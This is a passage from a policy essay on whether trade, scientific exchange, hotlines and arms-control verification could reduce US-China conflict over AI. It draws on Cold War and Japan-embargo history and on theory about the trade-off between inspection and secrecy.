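Many historians think Roosevelt meant to leave room for some oil sales. The officials who ran the freeze never released the money to pay for them, and within weeks the freeze had become a full embargo. Japan had less than two years' supply of oil at wartime rates. Every month of negotiation left the navy with less fuel, so the military pressed for a decision before the end of the year. Washington's terms for restoring trade included withdrawal from China, which Japan's leaders refused to accept. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December and then seized the oilfields of the East Indies.

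The embargo helps to explain why Japan attacked the United States, a country with a far larger economy, and why it did so that winter, but not why Japan wanted an empire. The United States had to choose between continuing to sell the oil that fuelled Japan's war of aggression in China and giving Japan a reason to strike soon.

Cutting off Japan's oil was so dangerous because Japan could not replace the oil at home, its stocks were running down, and it could take another supply by force. These conditions apply less to chips. A computer chip keeps working for years after delivery, and China can make some of its own, though not the best. The supply China could most easily try to seize is Taiwan's, but the plants there could not run for long without foreign machines and materials. A Chinese leader who felt the technology slipping out of reach might still be tempted to act early, but would not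 face a deadline like the one Japan faced as its oil ran down.

### Ties that one side can use as a weapon

Economic ties can also let one country threaten another. Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that when one partner needs the trade more, the other can use that dependence to coerce it. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman updated the idea for modern networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Payments, data and components often pass through a few hubs. A government that controls a hub can watch what goes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny a rival access (the "chokepoint effect"). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for instance, the United States used records from SWIFT, the network that carries messages between banks, to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and Europe.

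The usual statistics can miss a chokepoint. The US Geological Survey estimated that the United States imported only $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals from all countries in 2024, less than a thousandth of one per cent of American GDP. Yet rare earths go into the strong magnets used in cars, missiles and fighter jets, and China refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's supply. Losing this trade could stop a factory within weeks, even though it is close to zero on Oneal and Russett's measure.

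In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers soon ran short, and Ford briefly closed a plant in Chicago. The United States then restricted sales of chip-design software to China. By early July the two governments had agreed to let some of these exports resume in both directions. In October China announced much wider controls, which would have covered goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. Three weeks later, he and Xi met in Busan and agreed to suspend the newest measures for a year.

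Both governments backed away from the tariff fight after each found that it could hurt the other and be hurt in return, which can be read as proof that interdependence works. But the fight started partly because each side thought it would win, since the other depended on it. The threat of losing trade is also weaker when the dispute is over territory rather than tariffs. Europe's dependence on Russian gas did not prevent the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Moscow used the gas as leverage afterwards.

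Using a chokepoint also prompts the other side to find alternatives. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. China has likewise pushed its companies towards domestic chips. CSIS accepts that governments have good reason to reduce their dependence on a few dangerous products, but it objects to broad efforts to reduce trade, which it estimates would make conflict more likely on average.

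Copeland's theory suggests that if Washington and Beijing each expect the other to cut them off eventually, depending less on each other for chips and magnets would leave them less desperate when it happens. The risk is higher during the transition, because each side may want to use its leverage before it disappears. Ordinary trade in farm goods or machinery carries less of this danger, and both countries would still lose it in a war.

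The American chip sales of 2025 show how hard it is to use the same trade for both pressure and peace. In April, Washington stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip than the H200. It allowed sales to resume in July, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to the deal on magnets. Chinese officials soon discouraged companies from buying the chip. China had good reason to replace a supply that Washington could stop and then restart as part of a bargain. To give China a lasting stake in peace, the United States would have to keep selling during ordinary disputes, and so give up much of the leverage that made the sales attractive to Washington.

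## What scientific exchange did in the Cold War

The best evidence on whether contact between scientists prevents wars comes from the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists worked in each other's laboratories, argued about nuclear strategy and helped to prepare a joint space mission. People who want the United States and China to cooperate on AI often cite these contacts as a success for science diplomacy, the use of scientific contact and joint research to improve or stabilise relations between states.

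A good test of whether scientific exchange mattered is whether particular contacts changed what a government did. The absence of war between the United States and the Soviet Union is weaker evidence, because fear of nuclear retaliation alone could explain it.

### Who went, and on what terms

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first general exchange agreement on 27 January 1958, little more than a year after Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary. The agreement, known as Lacy-Zarubin after the diplomats who signed it, covered science, technology, education, farming, medicine, film, sport and the arts. In his *Statement by the President on the Agreement With the Soviet Union* (1958), Dwight Eisenhower hoped that such agreements would bring "a better understanding" between the two peoples.

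Moscow also wanted access to American technology, and Washington wanted Soviet citizens to see American life. American officials often delayed technical visits until Moscow accepted cultural ones, according to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), a history of cooperation between the two countries' academies of sciences.

The academies made their own agreement in July 1959. Over two years, each would send about 20 prominent scientists to lecture and see research, another 17 or 18 for month-long visits, and six for stays of five or six months. The receiving academy paid for lodging, medical care and research materials, while the sending academy paid salaries and fares. The text, which the National Research Council reprints, lists the subjects each side asked to study. Both lists included cancer, organ transplants and influenza. The Soviet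 list also included automatic control, information theory and gas dynamics, all of which have military uses. The American list also included solar physics, weather prediction and the reflexes of primates.

By the mid-1970s the academies were exchanging 167 person-months a year in each direction, equal to about 14 people from each side working abroad full time. A separate programme exchanged about 40 graduate students and young scholars a year. The former diplomat Yale Richmond estimated that about 50,000 Soviet citizens, including performers, athletes and officials, visited the United States under the exchanges between 1958 and 1988.

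So few scientists travelled that the exchanges could affect policy mainly through individuals who had influence or later gained it. Alexander Yakovlev and Oleg Kalugin were among the first Soviet students at Columbia University, where they arrived in 1958. Yakovlev became a close adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, and a chief architect of his policy of openness. Kalugin was already working for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, and rose to be one of its generals. Even in Yakovlev's case, the effect of the exchange is unclear, because he wrote harshly anti-American books for years after he went home.

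### Pugwash and the argument against missile defence

The best-known contacts were private. Twenty-two people from ten countries, nearly all of them scientists, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash in July 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. The Pugwash conferences have continued since. Their admirers credit them above all with helping to bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited defences against long-range missiles.

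By the early 1960s, some American scientists had concluded that such defences would make both countries less safe. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a defence that can stop 200. If A strikes first and destroys 800 of B's missiles, B can fire back only 200, and A's defence stops them all. If B fires all its missiles first, 800 get through. Each side therefore has a reason to attack first in a crisis. Without defences, B's 200 surviving missiles could still destroy A's cities, so A would gain nothing by striking. Defences would also encourage each side to build more missiles to overwhelm the other's.

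The American physicist Murray Gell-Mann helped present this argument at a Pugwash conference in India in January 1964. He and two colleagues, one of them a recent White House official, showed their paper to the Soviet delegation first. The head of the delegation, Mikhail Millionshchikov, called it "completely crazy" and said a Soviet government that adopted it "would not receive a single vote at the next election". That summer, at a physics conference near Moscow, he told Gell-Mann "it's not so crazy". Gell-Mann recounted both conversations in a 1997 filmed interview for the Web of Stories archive.

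Other evidence supports Gell-Mann's account of how Millionshchikov changed his mind. Rani notes in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* (2022) that Millionshchikov had held more informal meetings with American scientists in the meantime, and that two Americans who knew him thought these had won him over. According to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* in Physics Today, a group of Soviet scientists wrote in the 1980s that American physicists had persuaded the group's senior colleagues that missile defence was futile and counterproductive. The Americans had already proposed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1964, according to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989).

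It is much harder to show that Soviet scientists then persuaded Soviet leaders. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the best-known case that they did. He shows that the Soviet members of Pugwash had personal and institutional ties to the leaders, and argues that they used these ties at key moments. Rani examined his evidence step by step but found very little direct record of what the scientists told the leaders. Soviet secrecy could explain the gap.

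At least one Soviet leader remained unconvinced for years. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the case against missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin angrily rejected it, three years after Millionshchikov had accepted it. The meeting also shows that Soviet leaders could hear the argument from American officials without Pugwash's help.

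Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, gives more credit to experts inside the United States. He describes them as an epistemic community, a network of specialists whose recognised knowledge gives them influence over policy. He argues that they developed the idea of arms control at home, the American government adopted it as the basis for negotiations, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. But he adds that Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign, since they feared American technology, wanted to lock in equality with the United States, and hoped to improve relations and save money. Kaufman (1994), in *Organizational Politics and Change in Soviet Military Policy*, emphasises a struggle within the Soviet government, which civilian leaders won by redefining missile defence as more than a military question.

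Rani thinks it about equally likely that the scientists' advice was crucial and that Soviet leaders would have signed anyway, because they had already given up on making the technology work. Millionshchikov claimed much more influence for scientists. In a 1972 report to his academy, quoted in Evangelista's *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), he traced six international agreements to Pugwash proposals. He led the Soviet Pugwash group, so he had good reason to give Pugwash generous credit.

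Even on the favourable account, Pugwash is a precedent for talking to a rival, not for sharing technology with one. The Americans gave the Soviet scientists an argument about strategy, and accepting it did not help the Soviet Union build better missiles.

### Making a test ban checkable

Scientists made a more tangible contribution by working out how to check a ban on nuclear tests. In July and August 1958, experts from four Western and four Communist countries met in Geneva to decide whether they could detect secret explosions. Underground tests were the hardest problem, because they shake the ground much as earthquakes do. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake slides one block of rock past another. The two therefore produce different mixtures of seismic waves, but the difference is hard to see when the signals are weak.

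The experts agreed that about 170 monitoring stations on land, a few ships and some visits to suspicious sites could identify most explosions of five kilotons (a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb) or more. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a test ban that autumn, and all three stopped testing for almost three years.

More research then made an agreement harder to reach. Within months, data from new American tests showed that the experts had been too optimistic about telling explosions from earthquakes. Other American scientists calculated that a country could muffle a bomb's signal by a factor of 300 by exploding it in a huge cavern. The two superpowers could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and their 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

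Scientists returned to the problem in 1986. Gorbachev had stopped Soviet underground tests the previous August, but President Ronald Reagan had refused to join him. At a workshop in Moscow in May, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that his group and the Soviet Academy set up monitoring stations near both countries' test sites. The Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who advised Gorbachev, got his government's approval over a weekend. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and set up three stations around the main Soviet test site (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*).

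The scientists also set off chemical explosions to measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves, which affects estimates of a bomb's size. A common rule is that an explosion's seismic magnitude rises by about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in its power. If the rock at one site makes every signal 0.3 of a magnitude stronger, analysts who don't know this will overestimate a bomb's power by a factor of 10<sup>0.3/0.75</sup>, or about 2.5. The superpowers had agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and with this error a test at the limit would look like one of about 375 kilotons. The rock in Kazakhstan carries waves better than the rock in Nevada, and the Reagan administration had accused Moscow of probably breaking the limit. Better measurements could therefore show that a country was complying with the limit.

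In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to stop all but the smallest American nuclear tests as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and colleagues credit the vote partly to the Soviet display of openness. They helped organise the work, but their account is plausible because one of the congressional staff behind the measure had attended the Moscow workshop. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, and the Senate did not agree to a halt until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

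The stations gave foreigners access to an area the Soviet Union had kept closed, and they probably made later inspections easier for Moscow to accept. In 1988 the two governments let each other's scientists measure a nuclear test on site, and in 1990 they brought the 150-kiloton limit into force with new checks. But Gorbachev already wanted a test ban before the Americans arrived. The scientists gave him a way to show that he was serious, which eased the problem of private information, but they needed a leader willing to use it.

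### Apollo-Soyuz

President Richard Nixon and Kosygin agreed in May 1972 to join an American and a Soviet spacecraft in orbit. Engineers from both countries designed a docking system that fitted both craft, and the crews learned each other's languages and trained together. The two ships docked on 17 July 1975, and their commanders, Thomas Stafford and Alexei Leonov, shook hands through the hatch.

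Relations got worse anyway. Within months the Soviet Union and the United States were arming opposite sides in Angola's civil war, and in March 1976 President Gerald Ford stopped using the word "détente", the usual name for the easing of tensions in the early 1970s. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The United States let its space agreement with the Soviet Union lapse in 1982, after Poland's Communist government imposed martial law. American and Soviet engineers had discussed docking the new space shuttle with a Soviet station, but a shuttle first docked with the Russian station Mir in 1995, using a docking system derived from the 1975 design.

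The Apollo-Soyuz mission showed that rivals could build a complicated machine together when their leaders wanted them to. It may also have left some goodwill among the engineers, which would help explain why they could work together again after the Cold War. But the mission is not known to have changed any decision about war or weapons.

### What Moscow collected

American critics thought the exchanges mainly helped the Soviet armed forces. In January 1982 the deputy defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, complained of "a highly orchestrated, centrally directed effort" to gather militarily useful information, in a remark quoted by the National Academies. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* objected that Moscow mostly sent scientists who wanted to study American technology, along with a few ballet troupes and art exhibitions. A panel that surveyed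 more than 100 American participants for the US National Academy of Sciences in 1977 concluded that the Americans had probably taught more than they learned, though it thought the exchanges worthwhile.

The National Academy of Sciences then asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to examine how much the openness of American science was helping the Soviet military. The panel's report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), confirmed that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology with military uses. Some exchange visitors had carried out assignments to gather information outside their agreed fields. But the panel found that most of the technology had come through trade and espionage, and very little from universities and open research. A smaller group that saw intelligence reports agreed that this had been true so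 far, but warned that Soviet efforts at universities were growing.

The Corson report is good evidence that most of these exchanges were not a major source of leaks. It doesn't show that unrestricted exchange would have been equally safe, because American officials were already refusing some visas and keeping visitors out of certain laboratories. And a small share of a large loss could still have been harmful. The panel still preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy", because it thought broad controls would slow American research. In 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a similar policy, under which the results of basic research would stay unrestricted unless the government classified them.

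### Whether exchange causes good relations or follows them

Scientific contact usually increased after relations had improved. In *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* (Byrnes, 1976), a historian who took part in the exchanges finds that the number of people travelling lagged about two years behind political events. He dates the start of détente to 1969, yet fewer Americans went in 1971 than in almost any other year, and the number rose substantially only in 1973. The negotiations followed politics more closely. The two governments took seven weeks to agree on a reduced programme in 1964, as relations were cooling, but one week to agree on a larger one in 1970.

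Later events followed the same pattern. Washington let the general exchange agreement expire after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Reagan and Gorbachev revived it at their first summit in 1985. When the two academies signed a more generous agreement later in the decade, the American academy's president, Frank Press, said the impact of Gorbachev's reforms "was visible in our discussions", according to The Scientist's *U.S. Academy Encouraged By New Pact With Soviets*.

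If exchange had been a main cause of détente, it should have grown before relations improved. But the number of travellers is an imperfect guide. Academy visits fell in the early 1980s because the American government cut their budget, and a few well-connected people can matter more than hundreds of visiting students.

Some contacts also continued when relations were bad, and proved useful later. In February 1980 the American academy suspended joint conferences because Moscow had sent the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov into internal exile. It exempted arms control talks, and the two academies began a new series of these in January 1982. The Soviet scientists who benefited from the talks included Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, head of the Soviet space research institute. When Gorbachev came to power in 1985, Velikhov knew both the new leader and the Americans who could help him. Gorbachev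 wanted better relations for other reasons, but the contacts gave him people and proposals he could use at once.

Scientists' influence in Moscow also depended on how the Soviet Union was governed. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) points out that after 1989 Russian supporters of disarmament were freer to promote their ideas but less able to get them adopted. In the closed Soviet system, the leader had been hard to reach but could impose a policy once persuaded.

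### The weapons laboratories after 1991

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia could no longer properly pay its nuclear scientists or guard its nuclear material. In February 1992 the heads of American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other's sites, and their staff soon began joint physics experiments. Some of them had met in 1988, when the Americans and Soviets measured nuclear tests together. From 1994, under the laboratory-to-laboratory programme, they worked directly with each other to install locks, radiation detectors and computerised inventories at Russian nuclear facilities.

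An even larger project began with a proposal by Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, he suggested to a senior Soviet nuclear official that Moscow dilute the uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Von Hippel and colleagues report that between 1993 and 2013 the project diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power stations.

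Both projects had physical results that inspectors could see and count, but the number of thefts they prevented can only be inferred. Most of the work took place while Russia was weak, short of money and on fairly good terms with the United States. Most of the cooperation on guarding nuclear material ended in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea.

### The science agreement with China

The United States and China signed a science and technology agreement on 31 January 1979, during Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping's visit to Washington. Here too, the agreement followed a political rapprochement. The two countries had established diplomatic relations four weeks earlier, after drawing closer for most of a decade, largely because of their common hostility to the Soviet Union.

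The agreement produced valuable science. In the 1990s, for example, American and Chinese health researchers followed nearly 250,000 pregnancies in China and showed that folic acid pills taken before and during early pregnancy prevent serious birth defects. Cooperation survived the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989 and the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. This doesn't show that the agreement prevented a war, because trade, nuclear weapons and, at first, a shared enemy also gave the two countries reasons not to fight.

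By 2023 many members of Congress thought the agreement was helping China's armed forces. The two governments extended it for six months at a time, let it lapse in August 2024, and renewed it for five years that December. The new version covers only basic research between government agencies, and the State Department says it excludes critical and emerging technologies. These include AI and are the technologies that worry each government most.

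Evangelista doubts that the Soviet experience applies directly to China. Private contact between Americans and Soviet citizens was so rare that a few meetings could introduce new ideas and create friendships. American and Chinese researchers already meet often and read each other's work. He also asks whether Chinese scientists have the access to their leaders that some Soviet scientists had, and whether China's leaders would overrule their security officials. Another AI conference will therefore probably add less than the early Pugwash meetings did, unless its participants can reach both countries' leaders.

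## What hotlines and arms control achieved with the Soviet Union and with China

Between 1963 and 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, agreed on how their warships should behave near each other, and limited some of their nuclear forces. People who want agreements with China on AI often cite these measures as precedents, and several of the measures changed how the US and Soviet governments behaved. The United States has since made similar arrangements with China, but they have a much worse record.

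### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about half a day to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to connect their capitals directly. They chose a teletype, which prints written messages, because they feared that a telephone would encourage hasty decisions, emotional outbursts and mistranslation, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017).

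Leaders first used the line in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 19 messages in six days. The most useful one came after Israel attacked an American surveillance ship, the USS Liberty, killing 34 people. Investigators judged the attack an accident. According to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*, Johnson assured Kosygin that the American forces racing to the ship were not moving against the Soviet fleet. Moscow could check this because Soviet ships were watching the American fleet.

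Kosygin also used the line to make threats. On 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria, he warned that the Soviet Union would act, with force if necessary, unless Israel stopped. Johnson moved American warships closer to Syria, and the fighting ended that day.

Simon and Simon find that Moscow started every exchange except the one about the USS Liberty and treated the hotline as one diplomatic tool among many. But neither side used it between 12 May and 4 June, while the crisis was building and they might still have prevented the war. Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiation, partly because leaders have to reply before their diplomats can find out what is happening.

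By one count, there were 11 known episodes during the Cold War in which the United States or the Soviet Union used the hotline. President Richard Nixon used it over the war between India and Pakistan in 1971 and again during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. In 1973 the United States still put its forces on a higher nuclear alert after Moscow threatened to send troops to Egypt. *In Case of Emergency*, a History Channel article, adds an exchange over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, which went ahead regardless. Only the messages from 1967 are readily available to scholars, so nobody can say how often the hotline made a difference.

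### Warnings about nuclear accidents

The 1963 agreement did not say which events should prompt a message. The two governments partly filled this gap in September 1971 with an agreement on measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to tell the other at once about an accidental or unauthorised event that might set off a nuclear weapon, and about unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems. Each also promised to announce in advance any missile test that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

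The 1971 list of events that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to report to each other is the closest Cold War precedent for the AI incident channel of 2026, which still has no public list. But it left a lot to each side's judgement, because it required a warning about an accident or a radar contact only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the computers of the American air defence command, which then showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked other sensors and dismissed the alarm within minutes. An accident that one side has dealt with may still alarm the other when it finds out, and a few days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Jimmy Carter.

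Advance notice of missile tests was easier to make routine because the United States and the Soviet Union knew exactly when they had to give it. In 1988 they extended the practice to every launch of a long-range ballistic missile.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into an ocean-going one, and its ships and aircraft began to follow American fleets closely. Soviet destroyers collided with the American destroyer Walker two days in a row in May 1967. Moscow agreed to talks in late 1970, and the US Navy secretary, John Warner, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

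The agreement barred crews from aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships in mock attacks, or shining searchlights on them. At American insistence, it set no rules for submarines following other submarines, according to the reference entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The two navies also adopted signals for telling each other what they were about to do, and their officers met every year to go through complaints in private.

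Incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, writing in 1985, put the number of serious incidents at more than 100 a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in the year to June 1983. The agreement may not explain the whole fall, because the end of the Vietnam War also removed one reason for the fleets to crowd each other. But the Soviet fleet was larger by 1983, which created more chances for incidents.

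The best evidence that the agreement worked comes from September 1983, one of the worst months of the Cold War. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships harassed the Americans and Japanese searching for the wreckage. Washington protested through the agreement's procedure. The American admiral commanding the Pacific Fleet recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out" if the agreement meant anything, and the harassment stopped.

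The Incidents at Sea (INCSEA) agreement worked less well when the two sides disagreed about where ships had a right to sail. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed as its own but where Washington insisted on a right of passage. Still, the yearly meetings held under the agreement continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records one held seven years after Russia seized Crimea.

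### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements on nuclear forces on 26 May 1972, at the end of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The ABM Treaty, which Soviet and American scientists had discussed for years, allowed each country two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 amendment cut the limit to one site per country. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. It let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054.

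The freeze limited launchers but not warheads, so the United States could keep fitting 550 of its missiles with three warheads each, which raised their total from 550 warheads to 1,650. The Soviet Union soon did the same. The ABM Treaty achieved more, because it kept both countries from building large missile defences for 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Neither agreement allowed inspections. Each side monitored the other by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because of where it stood and which way it faced. Moscow denied the violation until 1989 and dismantled the radar only after a change of Soviet leadership.

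The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed on a similar one in 1972. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) credits better satellites for the later success, while *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) says the missiles had become easier to recognise. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and nuclear missiles. By 1971 the missiles were in underground silos, while spacecraft still took off from well-known launch pads. The explanations are compatible, but the second is less encouraging for AI, because better surveillance would help little if military and civilian systems looked the same.

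Nixon also had motives other than peace. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims of arms control agreements (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that his administration pursued all three at once in the ABM talks.

### What the United States told Moscow about nuclear locks

Supporters of sharing AI safety methods often point to permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. The Kennedy administration wanted them mainly for American weapons stationed with allies in Europe. Officials worried about "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One", according to documents published by the National Security Archive. Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962.

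That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at an arms control conference at the University of Michigan. American officials wanted Moscow to know about them because a Soviet officer who launched a missile without orders could start a war as easily as an American officer could. By some accounts, American scientists also explained the idea privately to Soviet colleagues.

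In a speech, McNaughton could convey the principle that a weapon should not arm until someone enters a code held by higher authority, but he could not teach Soviet engineers how to build a lock that a skilled technician couldn't bypass. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared "basic designs", but there is no public evidence that Washington handed over any hardware or detailed plans. It is also unclear how much the disclosure influenced the controls the Soviet Union later put on its own weapons.

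The locks are therefore a much stronger precedent for telling a rival about a useful safety idea than for joint technical work. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has compared this case with later American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises his finding that complex safety technology is harder to share because engineers from both countries have to work closely together, which requires trust and may expose secrets. An AI laboratory could likewise explain in a lecture why no single employee should be able to release a dangerous model. Helping a Chinese laboratory find flaws in its best model would be more like the later efforts.

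American and Chinese nuclear scientists worked together in the 1990s. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China was a latecomer and "eager to learn". The two countries' weapons laboratories began a programme on guarding nuclear material, but it ended in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Cooperation later resumed in a different form, and in 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing. Official contact on the subject had broken down by July 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. NTI still brings experts from both countries together at the centre.

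### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and production of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that claimed to do civilian work while developing weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik,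 defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted Russia's responsibility in 1992.

Sceptics see the Soviet breach of the biological weapons ban as part of a general pattern. The foreword to Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, praises the book for showing that Americans have spent a century trusting rivals to keep agreements, with results "predictably disadvantageous for the United States". The ban is a strong example of misplaced trust, but it harmed the United States less than the quotation implies. Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because his advisers thought they had little military value. The breach shows that a government can hide a huge forbidden programme inside a civilian industry when nobody is allowed to inspect it. That is a serious problem for any ban on military AI, which companies could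 develop in the same data centres as their commercial products.

### Why inspections are hard to accept

A country may refuse arms control inspections even if it has nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a transparency-security trade-off: inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own country attack.

Suppose country A inspects country B under an arms control agreement. B gains 30 by cheating if it goes unnoticed and loses 10 if A catches it, so B will comply only if A would catch it at least 75 per cent of the time (0.25 × 30 = 0.75 × 10). Keeping the agreement is worth 20 to A. Attacking B is worth −10 to A without inspections, but inspectors may learn where B's defences are weak, which would make an attack worth more. If inspections good enough to catch 75 per cent of cheating would raise the value of an attack to 15, A does better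 by keeping the agreement, so the agreement can work. If they would raise it to 35, A does better by attacking. B can foresee this, so it refuses the inspections, and A then refuses the agreement because it can't tell whether B is cheating.

In this theory, fear of cheating is not enough to prevent an agreement. If inspections revealed no useful secrets, the two sides could always make them strict enough, even when successful cheating would bring a decisive advantage. The theory therefore implies that high stakes alone don't make an AI treaty impossible. Inspectors have to see more when the stakes are high, but the treaty fails only if the inspected country can't safely show it to them.

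Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein and reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting against him. To show that he had no weapons, Saddam would have had to open his palaces and the office that ran his personal security. American officials took his refusal as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

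Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections in their own factories either. The treaty the two countries signed in 1987 gave inspectors access to only one missile factory in each country. A sensor at the Soviet plant's exit could detect whether a missile was of a banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. The START treaty that followed let inspectors stay at certain sites around the clock and check any vehicle or container big enough to hold a forbidden item, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024).

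Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes from a few arms races they chose, although these account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Domestic politics and ambition also kept countries from agreeing. But the trade-off explains well which weapons the superpowers limited, since most of their agreements covered things they could count from space.

### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe extend the theory to dual-use technology. They argue that inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military uses are hard for an outsider to distinguish from its civilian ones, and that they might see more unrelated secrets when armed forces and companies use the technology widely. They classified 24 weapon technologies and compared the attempts to control them.

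| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits checked by satellite | Battleships in the 1920s: limits checked by ordinary intelligence |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel production: limits with close inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right of this table the "dead zone", because inspectors would need to look closely and would see too much. The Biological Weapons Convention is the one agreement they find there, and it had no working verification. They expect AI to fall there too. The difference between a military and a civilian model may lie deep in the code, and a government that let inspectors study that code could expose many other military and commercial systems.

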